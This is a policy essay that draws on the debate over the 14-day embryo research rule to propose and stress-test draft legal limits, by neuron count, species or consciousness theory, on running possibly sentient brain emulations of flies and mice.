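Appleby and Bredenoord (2018), in *Should the 14-day rule for embryo research become the 28-day rule?*, want to double the limit. The extra time would fill the gap in knowledge about the third and fourth weeks of development. It would also let scientists check whether gene editing, or eggs and sperm grown from stem cells, produce healthy embryos before anyone uses these techniques to start a pregnancy.

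One objection is that an embryo becomes a distinct individual after day 14, and so is more likely to become a person. They give the familiar reply that a research embryo has no future anyway, and add that it's unclear why destroying it two weeks later would be worse. Another objection is that the embryo might feel pain, and they reply that an embryo at day 28 has no working neural connections or senses.

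Sophia McCully made a similar case in 2021, relying partly on the philosopher Elselijn Kingma's view that an embryo too old to implant has no potential to become a person. Blackshaw and Rodger answer that this reasoning would permit experiments on a fetus kept outside the womb at 20 weeks or more. The argument would also fail once artificial wombs existed, even for younger embryos. Blackshaw and Rodger's objection applies to Appleby and Bredenoord's reply too, because an embryo that its keepers intend to destroy lacks a future at any age.

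So the limit has to rest on the absence of pain, which doesn't obviously justify stopping at 28 days. Even the researchers who recently argued for an earlier date than usual put the first possible pain at about 12 weeks. Supporters of 28 days also argue that from around that age, scientists can study tissue from miscarriages and terminated pregnancies instead. That makes 28 days a sensible limit for researchers to ask for, but the argument depends on what clinics can supply, and the Nuffield Council notes that this tissue is hard to get. If it became unavailable, the same reasoning would support a later limit.

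A 2025 comment in *Nature* by De Los Angeles and colleagues, quoted in Briefly's *Human embryo research*, instead bases the cut-off on a visible fact about the embryo, the closure of the neural tube. This resembles one of the 1984 proposals, but without the safety margin. Neural development starts at around day 17, and the earlier proposal would have set the limit a few days before that. The tube finishes closing at about four weeks.

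Blackshaw and Rodger also think the request is premature. Laboratories didn't reach the second week until 2016, and most discoveries were still coming from the first seven days when Blackshaw and Rodger wrote. A drafter could turn this objection into a condition by requiring anyone who asks to move a limit to show what researchers have learned within it and which important question they can answer only beyond it. For a mouse emulation, the applicant would have to explain why a fly model, or a single region of a mouse brain, wouldn't be enough.

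Other defenders of the fourteen-day limit care less about the embryo than about the compromise behind the rule. Cavaliere (2017), in *A 14-day limit for bioethics*, describes a debate between people who opposed all embryo research and people who wanted it to continue for as long as it was technically feasible, in which neither side got what it wanted. *Are we ready for the revision of the 14-day rule?* (2022) reports the view that the rule should stay until society has discussed it more widely, because its authority is political. It does seem unfair for one side to reopen a compromise as soon as its own concession starts to restrict it.

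Still, people in 2026 needn't be bound by a bargain struck in 1984 if they no longer want it. In a 2017 YouGov poll of 1,740 people, cited by the Nuffield Council, 48 percent favoured extending the limit from 14 to 28 days, 19 percent wanted to keep it, 10 percent wanted to ban embryo research and 23 percent didn't know. Few of those people can have thought about the question before, so the poll is weak evidence of a considered view, but it hardly suggests that the public thinks the 14-day limit must never change.

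A third option is to replace the number with a stage of development or a committee's judgement. In *How and Why to Replace the 14-Day Rule*, the bioethicist Sarah Chan is open to moving the limit but wants it to stay in days. She asks how researchers who must stop before some feature appears will know where the limit is until they have passed it. She also thinks the public won't trust a limit that the experimenters interpret. Both points apply to a law that requires emulation developers to stop before their model can suffer. Case-by-case review avoids the first problem because a committee can set a date for each project, but the committee then has to justify every date.

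### Whether a moved limit keeps moving

Opponents of an extension often say that it would start a slippery slope. In *Which Slopes Are Slippery?* (1985), the philosopher Bernard Williams separated two claims that this phrase combines. One is that there is no principled place to stop, because each step is too small to matter. The other is that people will in fact keep going. He pointed out that a distinction can be hard to defend by argument and still be effective in practice. The voting age, for example, doesn't fall a day at a time, even though no one can explain why a person should be able to vote at 18 but not a day earlier.

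Blackshaw and Rodger's objection about 20-week fetuses belongs with the first claim. It shows that one argument for 28 days has no natural stopping point, which is a good reason to reject that argument, but it doesn't show that Parliament would ever accept experiments on fetuses that old. McCully says worries about a slippery slope are unjustified because the law prohibits research past the limit. The law does bind laboratories, but Parliament can move the limit again at any time.

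To predict whether lawmakers will keep going, we need to explain why one decision would make the next more likely. The law professor Eugene Volokh described several ways this can happen in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003).

One is that the first decision makes the next one easier to carry out. A city that installs street cameras that don't record can cheaply add recording later. The same applies to embryo research. Appleby and Bredenoord list among the benefits of a longer limit that scientists would learn how to keep embryos alive for longer. A laboratory that had learned to do this for four weeks would already know much of what it needed to reach five.

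People may also take their moral cues from the law, so that permitting one thing makes the next seem more acceptable. The Nuffield Council raises a similar concern that if Britain extended its limit after years of public discussion, countries that had held none might treat the result as settled.

Volokh also observes that people rarely organise against small changes. According to Blackshaw and Rodger, some supporters of an extension, including Bredenoord, proposed in 2021 to raise the limit by two or three days at a time, with public consultation before each increase. This sounds more cautious than jumping to 28 days, and it lets everyone learn from each step. But reaching day 28 would take five to seven steps, and few people would think any one of them worth opposing. The same would be true of a neuron limit. If a law started at 100,000 neurons, ten doublings would carry it past the 70 million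 of a mouse brain, and each time the developers could say they were asking only to double the legal limit.

A change in who has power is the mechanism that should most worry drafters of emulation law. Embryo research is a small field with few commercial backers. But a company that had won permission to sell experiments on emulated mice would have money, employees and customers by the time it asked for permission to do more, while the emulations would still have no vote.

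The British record offers some support to both sides. The numerical limit has not changed since 1990. But in 2001 Parliament widened the purposes for which researchers could use embryos, on which nobody had set a bright line. The permitted purposes had mostly concerned fertility and inherited disease, and Parliament extended them to serious disease generally.

Chan replies that some slopes ought to be slippery. Her examples are votes for women, same-sex marriage and bans on discrimination, which societies reached by steps that opponents called slopes and most of us now call progress. She compares the fourteen-day limit to a fence that people can stand behind while they inspect the ground and decide whether to move the fence. Her examples show that a series of changes isn't bad in itself. But each of those changes gave rights to people who had been denied them, whereas raising a research limit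 withdraws protection. They are more like a future decision to tighten an emulation limit because the models turned out to matter more than anyone had thought.

### Why an arbitrary number can hold

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling offered an explanation of why people settle on arbitrary limits. He asked people where and when they would try to meet a stranger in New York if the two couldn't communicate. Many chose Grand Central Station at noon. The station had no special merit as a meeting place, except that each person expected the other to think of it. Schelling called such a solution a focal point, and he thought that countries limit wars in the same way. Two enemies can tacitly agree on "no poison gas" but would struggle to agree on "a little gas", because no particular amount is the obvious one. He wrote that one can at least ask "If not here, where?"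 in defense of a weakly justified limit.

The fourteen-day limit on embryo research is a round number of weeks, and many countries use it. Anyone who wants to replace it has to persuade everyone else to agree on the same new limit, and several have been proposed.

| Limit | What supports it |
|---|---|
| 14 days | The existing rule, and the usual end of twinning |
| 16 or 17 days | A first step of two or three days |
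| 21 days | The philosopher John Harris's proposal, for its scientific value |
| 28 days | No working neural connections, and later tissue is available from other sources |
| 40 days | The earliest arrival of the soul in some Jewish and Islamic thought |

BioEdge reported that Harris called for a 21-day limit. The 40-day figure comes from the Nuffield Council's survey of religious views, and the Council warns that the figure doesn't endorse all research before day 40. Of the new numbers, 28 days probably has the best chance of becoming a focal point, because it is exactly four weeks and the HFEA has recommended it.

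It might still be weaker than fourteen was. The old number was strong partly because people expected that nobody would move it, and once lawmakers have moved a limit soon after it began to bind, researchers have reason to plan for the next move. Britain's abortion law suggests that this isn't inevitable. In 1990 Parliament lowered the general time limit for abortion from 28 weeks to 24, through the same Act that created the fourteen-day limit. The accepted reason for the abortion limit was the point at which a fetus could survive, and doctors had become better at keeping very premature babies alive. In 2008 MPs voted on several proposals to lower the limit again and rejected them all. A limit can apparently hold after lawmakers change it if the change follows from the accepted reason for the old limit.

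For emulation, a category may resist gradual loosening better than a number. "No mammals" is easier to remember than "no more than 10 million neurons", and a developer can't ask to raise it by 10 percent. If lawmakers dropped the limit at mammals, the next obvious limits would be primates and then humans, so they would face a few large decisions that people would notice. But a category has the defects of any species limit, including arguments about which species a blended model represents.

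### How the reasons age

As scientists learn more, a countable limit keeps its meaning, but the reasons for it may become outdated. The wording of a limit based on a theory keeps up with the science, so nobody can be sure from year to year what it forbids. The reasons behind the fourteen-day rule suggest how much a theory-based limit would have moved.

If Parliament had forbidden research on any embryo that had become "a definite individual", the limit might have stayed at about two weeks, because most embryologists still think that twinning normally ends when the primitive streak appears. But Blackshaw and Rodger cite evidence that conjoined twins can, very rarely, arise as late as day 21, which would add a week. They also cite a model proposed in 2013 in which identical twins separate at the fertilised egg's first division, which would remove nearly all of the two weeks. Neither this model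 nor the usual one has definitive evidence. Under such a law, the same experiment could have become illegal and then legal again as scientific opinion changed.

A limit based on the nervous system would have moved as well. The Warnock committee put the first neural development at day 17. *Are we ready for the revision of the 14-day rule?* describes a 2021 analysis of rare human material from 16 to 19 days after fertilisation, in which neural differentiation had not begun. Over roughly the same period, some researchers lowered their estimate of when pain is first possible from 24 weeks to 12. The 2021 analysis suggests that a limit based on the nervous system could be later than people had thought, while the revised pain estimate suggests that it should be earlier.

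These shifts would be acceptable if disinterested people decided what they meant, but often the people bound by a rule decide. In 1996 the Dickey Amendment banned US federal funding for research in which embryos are destroyed. After scientists first obtained stem cells from human embryos two years later, the general counsel of the health department, which distributes the money, decided that the ban covered only the act of destruction. If someone else paid for that, the department could fund research on the resulting cells. Kheriaty, who recounts this in *On Embryo-Destructive Research*, opposes embryo research and regards the decision as a creative evasion. The wording does permit the department's reading, but it is hard to believe that the department would have looked for it if it hadn't wanted to fund the work.

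Officials can also interpret a rule so that it forbids more. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics says that research on embryo models in Australia has effectively halted because a legal interpretation treats the models as embryos. A law that forbade "models capable of suffering" could be interpreted too narrowly or too broadly. Developers' lawyers could adopt a theory of consciousness that exempted their emulations, and a hostile regulator could adopt one that covered even simple devices such as thermostats.

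It is harder to notice when a countable limit has failed. If the reason for a neuron limit disappears, inspectors will keep enforcing it, and if a discovery shows that much smaller models can suffer, inspectors will keep approving them. Neither case forces anyone to decide whether to change the limit, so the law must require that decision.

### Writing the terms of revision

A drafter can begin by stating what the limit is for. If an emulation law defined its neuron limit as a proxy for the risk of suffering, a company couldn't justify a higher limit merely by showing that larger models were profitable. But stating a purpose can weaken political support. People supported the fourteen-day limit on embryo research for incompatible reasons, and a statute that named one of those reasons might have lost the votes of people who held the others. A stated purpose also tempts developers to seek exemptions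 by arguing that their own models are harmless. The law could prevent this by making the purpose relevant only when lawmakers revise the limit, and not when inspectors apply it.

The law can also set a review date before anyone reaches the limit. This answers Warnock's worry, because nobody could say that scientists had raised the matter only when it suited them. Australia's embryo research laws of 2002 required an independent review after two years. In 2005 the reviewers recommended that Parliament allow scientists to clone embryos for research. Parliament agreed the next year but kept the fourteen-day limit.

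Scheduled reviews can run late, however. France's bioethics laws of 1994 and 2004 each required Parliament to re-examine them within five years, but they were replaced after ten and seven years respectively. The 2011 law allowed seven years, and its replacement took ten. The next re-examination is due by 2028, and Willows (2026), in *Embryo research and stem cells in France*, already considers what it might mean for embryos and embryo models. The Nuffield Council's report on the fourteen-day rule is also late. Emulation research could advance faster than a fixed schedule anticipates, so it would be safer to start a review when somebody first runs a model a tenth of the size of the limit, or after five years, whichever comes first.

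Another drawback of regular reviews is that people who want a limit loosened need to win only once. Suppose each review has a 20 percent chance of loosening the limit without good reason. Over six reviews, the chance of this happening at least once is 1 − 0.8⁶, or about 74 percent. The risk is smaller if reviewers can also tighten the limit, and if they have to consider at each review whether the last change was a mistake.

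The law must also specify what happens while a review is unfinished. A default stop keeps the old limit in force until the reviewers decide, so delay benefits opponents of the research instead of developers. This happened in the United States after 1979. Federal rules required the Ethics Advisory Board, which had proposed the first fourteen-day limit, to approve any funding for research on IVF embryos. Kheriaty explains that this requirement stayed in force after the board lapsed and blocked funding until Congress repealed it in 1993. For more than a decade, officials could block funding without giving a reason, by appointing no one to the board. A drafter could require the legislature to vote if the reviewers miss their deadline by a year, with the old limit staying in force until the vote.

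The opposite default also exists. Under British rules described in MHRA's *Launch of clinical trial reforms* (2026), certain changes to a clinical trial are approved automatically unless the medicines regulator raises concerns within 14 days. Only changes that introduce no new safety concerns qualify. This default would suit a small correction to an emulation that reviewers had already approved, but it would be reckless for a request to exceed the limit, because an overworked office would be approving possible suffering by failing to respond in time.

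The law should also specify what evidence would justify a change. It could reasonably require less evidence to tighten a limit than to loosen it, because a project can resume after an unnecessary delay, but nobody can undo suffering. Reviewers might want two independent teams to find that models just above the limit lack something that suffering requires before they loosen it. One credible study might be enough to tighten it temporarily, with the reduction lapsing unless the reviewers confirmed it within a year. However, scientists may never be able to produce the evidence for loosening. Chan describes a similar paradox in embryo research, where the limit forbids the experiments that would show what lies beyond it. If no possible finding would satisfy the standard, the drafter should state that the limit is a permanent ban.

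Somebody independent of the researchers has to judge this evidence. The 1990 Act disqualified doctors and embryo researchers from chairing the HFEA. That keeps out people who would gain directly, but a regulator can still come to share the aims of the field it supervises. When the HFEA recommended a longer limit, it said its proposals would help Britain remain a country where "scientific and clinical innovation can flourish". This is a legitimate aim for a government, but a slightly odd one for the body that decides whether embryos have enough protection. A drafter might do better to let one body license projects and another recommend changes to the limit.

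The last safeguard is an outer limit that reviewers can't waive, such as the 28-day maximum in the HFEA's proposal. The Nuffield Council's plan for embryo models would similarly combine a few statutory bans with a "regulatory sandbox", a supervised space where regulators try out more flexible rules for everything else. Researchers may come to treat an outer limit as a target, and in time it will face the same pressures as the fourteen-day limit does now.

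How well a limit holds depends largely on who can change it. On 9 August 2001, President George W. Bush allowed federal funding for research on embryonic stem cells, but only if scientists had obtained the cells before that date. This was a nearly perfect bright line, because nobody could evade it with a new technique or had a reason to destroy another embryo in the hope of a grant. It lasted less than eight years because a president had set it and his successor was free to drop it.

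## Three draft gates tried on four emulation projects

Rules about who may change a limit matter only if the limit works. One way to test limits is to draft some and apply them to projects that people are already running or planning. The three drafts below are illustrations, kept short so that their gaps are easy to find.

- Gate A, a countable limit: "Nobody may run a closed-loop emulation without a licence if it derives from a vertebrate or cephalopod, or has more than one million neurons."
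- Gate B, a limit based on a theory: "Nobody may run an emulation that meets the consciousness indicators of global workspace theory unless the regulator has approved the run."
- Gate C, a combination: "Anyone who wants to run an emulation of more than one million neurons must first submit it for review. Reviewers must consider indicators from several theories of consciousness, and may set conditions. They may not approve an emulation of more than 100 million neurons."

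In all three draft gates, "emulation" includes a model of part of a brain, regardless of how its developers got the data. An emulation is closed-loop if it controls a real or simulated body whose movements change the emulation's next sensory input.

Gate B names global workspace theory because Butlin, Long and colleagues spelled out four indicators for it in 2023. The indicators are specialised parts that work in parallel, a workspace of limited capacity, a way to broadcast its contents to all the parts, and attention that lets the system use the workspace to work through a task step by step.

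The outer limit in Gate C is a little above the size of a mouse brain. It would have prohibited the Fudan University simulation, even though the simulation's wiring was largely guessed. Any limit that nobody can waive will sometimes stop a project that reviewers would have approved.

### What others have proposed

Published proposals for overseeing this research mostly describe how developers and reviewers should behave, and leave open which models need review. Butlin and Lappas (2025), in *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research*, offer five principles for organisations to adopt voluntarily or for funders to require. One is to advance in phases towards systems that are more likely to be conscious, and to consult outside experts about whether to continue. Butlin and Lappas want even advanced AI developers with no interest in consciousness to sign up, because these developers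 might create it by accident. PRISM, a partnership that studies the possibility of sentient machines, has adopted the principles.

Under this form of staged oversight, each organisation decides for itself when it has reached a new stage, so a company that doubts its emulation could be conscious can sincerely conclude that it is still in the first stage. Under Gate C, the company does not make that decision.

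Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, call for legal and ethical standards on fidelity, with a minimum set of tests for every emulation that would compare its neural activity and skills with the original's. Reviewers under Gate C could use the results, but a low score shouldn't exempt an emulation, because a badly copied mouse might suffer more than a well copied one. The tests don't exist yet, and Zanichelli and colleagues list the lack of standard evaluation criteria among the field's main problems.

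The *Ethics Framework* of the Carboncopies Foundation, where Linssen and Koene work, calls for oversight mechanisms "before they are needed" and outlines principles for safety review, transparency and accountability. Chomanski would rather rely on competition. He imagines human emulations earning money and paying rival agencies to protect them, but he concedes that this wouldn't work for animals, which can't sign contracts. The published proposal closest to Gate C is probably the "review trigger" that participants at the Asilomar Conference suggested for organoids, although nobody has yet set a number for it.

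### The verdicts

The gates differ in what an applicant has to prove and in who could check it.

| Gate | What the applicant supplies | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|
| A | The source of the wiring, the neuron count, and whether there is a body | An inspector with the model's files |
| B | Recordings that show whether information reaches the whole model | Specialists with the code and a powerful enough computer |
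| C | The neuron count and, above one million, evidence on several theories and a plan to prevent pain | An inspector for the count, a panel for the rest |

The next table gives each verdict, followed by the error it risks.

| Project | Gate A | Gate B | Gate C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amateur fly, about 166,000 neurons | No licence. Misses any suffering in flies | Probably no approval. Amateurs may misjudge their own models | No review. Misses any suffering in flies |
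| Company's embodied fly, about 140,000 neurons | No licence. Misses any suffering in flies | Depends on how strictly officials define a broadcast. Could err either way | No review. Misses any suffering in flies |
| Mouse cortex without a body, 9 million neurons | No licence. Misses any suffering without a body | Unknown until someone tests it. The test could itself cause suffering | Review. May delay harmless medical research |
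| Planned whole mouse, about 70 million neurons | Licence needed. May be granted with no protection for the mouse | Approval needed if the model has a workspace. The team may not know | Review with conditions. The conditions may be wrong |

Both flies get the same result under Gates A and C. Anyone can check this because the amateur's connectome is public and Eon Systems has published its neuron count. Under Gate B, an amateur would have to work out whether the model has a workspace. That is easy for the Beat Saber fly, which fails when someone changes the song, but much harder for a program that uses more of the fly's real wiring. Mineault says getting an intact connectome to run a full loop from sensation to movement is still a research-grade problem, so few hobbyists could also test it for signs of consciousness.

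An inspector could test Eon's fly for a workspace by giving it gradually stronger tastes of sugar. Outsiders could try this on the brain model, whose code is public. But when The Decoder reported on the project in March 2026, Eon had not released the code that connects the brain to the body.

Gate B would also give Eon a reason to describe its fly as a good copy to customers but not to inspectors. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* asked whether the model showed a known marker of working memory, a patch of activity that tracks which way the fly is facing. Finding this would make Eon's claim to have emulated a fly more credible, but it would also suggest that the model retains information, which workspace theorists might count as a small step towards consciousness.

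The gates' results differ most for the mouse cortex. It comes from a vertebrate and has nine times as many neurons as Gate A allows, yet it needs no licence because it has no body. Researchers who run embodied models of larval zebrafish would need one, although the whole larva has only about 100,000 neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues say such models already exist.

Nobody can yet say whether the simulated cortex needs approval under Gate B, because the published simulation shows it at rest and a test for a workspace needs a stimulus. An independent checker would also need a supercomputer like Fugaku, which has 158,976 processing nodes.

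Under Gate C, the cortex goes to review. Birch (2024) notes in *When is a brain organoid a sentience candidate?* the consensus that a brain-dead human is not sentient, so the reviewers might doubt that a cortex without a brainstem could be. A workspace theorist might answer that broadcasting happens mostly in the cortex. The reviewers could reasonably allow runs at rest with few conditions and require a separate application before the team simulates epileptic seizures, one of the uses that the University of Electro-Communications and its American partners have in mind.

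All three gates could stop the planned whole-mouse emulation, but only Gate C gives much guidance on what happens next. Gate A requires a licence without giving grounds for granting or refusing one. Gate B requires the team to predict whether a model it hasn't run will have a workspace, and the team may not know. Birch told IEEE Spectrum, in *Worry About Sentient AI*, that he worries we might create sentient AI by accident long before we realise it. A gate that depends on developers recognising the signs of sentience is weak protection against such an accident.

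Reviewers under Gate C would at first know little more than the team. Eon is still collecting the wiring and recordings it needs for a mouse, according to M2now's *Flies In The Machine*. But they could approve a short, painless test run before deciding about longer ones. The reviewers might still choose the wrong conditions, for instance by switching off pain but overlooking fear.

### Trying to get round the drafts

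*Splitting the mouse.* The company could divide its 70 million neurons among 70 programs of one million each. None would exceed the limit or need review under Gate C. Gate A also covers any closed-loop emulation of a vertebrate, but the company could have one program receive sensory input and another move the body, so no single program formed a loop. Gate B is harder to evade because workspace theory already treats a brain as many separate systems that share information, but the company could still claim that each program was a separate run.

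An inspector couldn't treat splitting an emulation across processors as a sign of cheating. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a mouse emulation needs one to two terabytes of memory, while the advanced processor they use for comparison holds 288 gigabytes. Even honest engineers would have to spread the emulation over four to seven of these processors.

This wording would repair all three drafts: "Programs count as one emulation if their model neurons exchange signals, directly or through stored files." The Asilomar Conference report similarly counts joined organoids by adding up their neurons. The rule would burden laboratories that link small models for ordinary scientific reasons. It would also cover virtual flies that share an arena and hear one another's songs, since they exchange signals through their senses, but it would be odd to count them as one brain. If the law exempted signals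 that pass through the senses, a company could call the cable between its programs a sense. Inspectors would then have to judge whether the source animal has such a sense, which would make the limit slightly harder to apply.

*Removing the body.* Gate A would not require a licence for the whole-mouse emulation if it had no body. The drafter could fix this by requiring a licence for "a closed-loop emulation that derives from a vertebrate or cephalopod, or any emulation of more than one million neurons". The mouse cortex emulation would then need a licence too, as would large and probably harmless models such as one of the human cerebellum. Someone could still hurt an emulated zebrafish larva without a body and not need a licence, because it has fewer than one million neurons. Covering every vertebrate model would close that gap, but it would also require a licence for routine work such as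 the 50,000-neuron models of mouse visual cortex that Asimov Press mentions.

The verdicts under Gates B and C stay the same, since workspace theory doesn't require a body and a neuron count doesn't depend on one. But reviewers would have less evidence, because they couldn't watch the mouse limp or flinch. They might also worry less than they should. According to the blog post *The edge of sentience in AI*, Birch began to take sentient AI seriously when he learned that someone had loaded a model of a worm's 302 neurons into a Lego robot, which then behaved like a worm. The neurons would have been the same without the robot. Gate C therefore needs a sentence such as "Conditions on painful stimulation apply whether or not the emulation has a body." This adds little burden, except that scientists who want to study pain circuits in isolation would have to justify doing so.

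*Running a thousand copies.* Gates A and C leave unclear whether permission for one mouse covers its copies. Gate B requires approval for each run, but a regulator facing a thousand identical applications would soon approve them in bulk. Butlin and Lappas list how to count systems at risk of suffering among the difficult questions that conscious AI would raise.

Adding up the neurons in all the copies that run at once would still leave a loophole in Gate C. Two mice run together would have 140 million neurons and break the outer limit, but the company could run them one after another, which would cause just as much suffering over a longer period. The rule would also require review for anyone who ran eight copies of Eon's fly together, since they would have 1.12 million neurons.

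A better wording would be "An approval covers a stated number of simulated hours, which all copies share." But scientists need repeated runs to tell a real effect from chance. If reviewers allow too few hours, the experiment may prove nothing, and any suffering it caused will have been wasted. The new wording also wouldn't protect simulated flies, because a model below one million neurons needs no approval however many copies someone runs.

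*Changing the favoured theory.* Suppose the regulator approves the mouse, and a year later most experts abandon global workspace theory. As written, Gate B would still require officials to enforce it. If the drafter replaced the theory's name with "the leading theory of consciousness", the law could change overnight. A switch to integrated information theory would exempt every emulation on an ordinary computer. A switch to recurrent processing theory would probably bring in Eon Systems' fly, whose visual system the company borrowed from a recurrent network, one in which signals loop back.

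The regulator could instead publish a list of accepted theories each year, with the rule that "a change to the list applies to an approved project from its next scheduled review". Developers would know which theories applied to their project until then. But if a newly added theory implied that the mouse was in pain, the mouse might stay in pain for months until the review.

Gate C is less exposed to shifts in expert opinion, because no single theory determines which projects need review and reviewers can change the conditions. They need the power to do so during a run, so the draft should add: "Reviewers may pause an approved emulation if new evidence makes suffering more likely." A pause is much easier on an emulated mouse than on a living one, because the team can save its state and stop the program, and the mouse experiences nothing until someone restarts it. The developers bear the cost,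 since they have to pay staff and investors while they wait and can't predict when a pause will happen.

A new theory would change nothing under Gate A, which is convenient for developers but a serious fault if the theory suggests that a brain the size of a fly's can suffer.

### If the mouse works

Suppose the whole-mouse project succeeds, and the emulation finds food, hides from danger and matches recordings from living mice that its developers didn't use to build it. The company will want to go further. After the fly demonstration, Futurism quoted Eon's co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross as saying that the question for the mouse becomes one "of scale, not of kind". He could say the same about a human brain once the mouse worked.

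Gate A would require the same licence for a human emulation as for a mouse emulation, even though the human one has about 1,200 times as many neurons. Officials who had licensed the mouse emulation without giving reasons would find it hard to explain why they were refusing the human one.

Under Gate B, researchers could use the working mouse emulation to find out which patterns of activity go with which behaviour, and so define a broadcast more precisely. Officials would learn from this, but they still wouldn't know whether a broadcast in software produces experience.

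Gate C would lead to two separate decisions. In one, reviewers would use the first mouse project's results to consider further mouse projects, and could relax or tighten the conditions. They would probably see many cheaper versions. Linssen and Koene expect companies to compete on cost, and explain that halving a simulation's time step typically doubles the computation it needs. A company could therefore save about half its computing bill by doubling the step, but the simulation would be less accurate, so reviewers would have to check whether the cheaper mouse still responded normally to pain relief. The legislature would make the other decision, about larger brains. Even a rat has about 200 million neurons, which is over the outer limit, so the company would have to persuade the legislature to move it.

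Success would also make the mouse easier for others to run. According to figures from Zanichelli and colleagues, a single advanced processor is already fast enough, and the main obstacle is memory. If the company published its files, a well-equipped hobbyist might soon do to the mouse what programmers did to the fly within days. Reviewers could forbid publication as a condition of approval, but outsiders would then be unable to check the company's claims, as critics complained about Eon's fly. As a compromise, the company could give the files only to inspectors and a few independent laboratories, though the public would have to trust them.

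### Whether the number hides a judgement

The most serious objection to Gate C is that its neuron limit depends on an unstated judgement about sentience. One million neurons isn't a natural boundary. The draft sets the limit there because that leaves out flies and includes mice, which looks like a decision that mice matter and flies don't. A bee's brain has about a million neurons, so a small difference in how developers count them could decide whether an emulated bee gets any protection. The Asilomar Conference report says that scientists increasingly regard honeybees as potentially sentient.

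A defender of Gate C can reply that the neuron count only determines which researchers must answer questions. Nobody has found that a model of 900,000 neurons can't suffer, or that one of 1.1 million can. The larger model goes to reviewers, who may conclude that it needs no protection. Tax authorities similarly audit large companies more often than small ones, without assuming that small companies are honest.

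This is a good reply for developers of larger models, because setting a number doesn't prejudge their case. It is less convincing for the flies, because if nobody has to answer questions about them, the practical result is the same as if the law had declared them incapable of suffering. The drafter can partly fix this by stating in the law that a model below the limit is unreviewed rather than presumed harmless, and by letting the regulator call in any smaller project on specific evidence of suffering. Hobbyists would then lose some of the certainty that made a number attractive, since a few of them might have to answer questions.

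The reply doesn't work for the outer limit, which stops a project no matter what its developers could say in its favour. A ban at 100 million neurons has to rest on some judgement about what larger brains might suffer and how far to trust reviewers. The legislature should make that judgement openly and give its reasons, because developers will eventually ask it to change the number.
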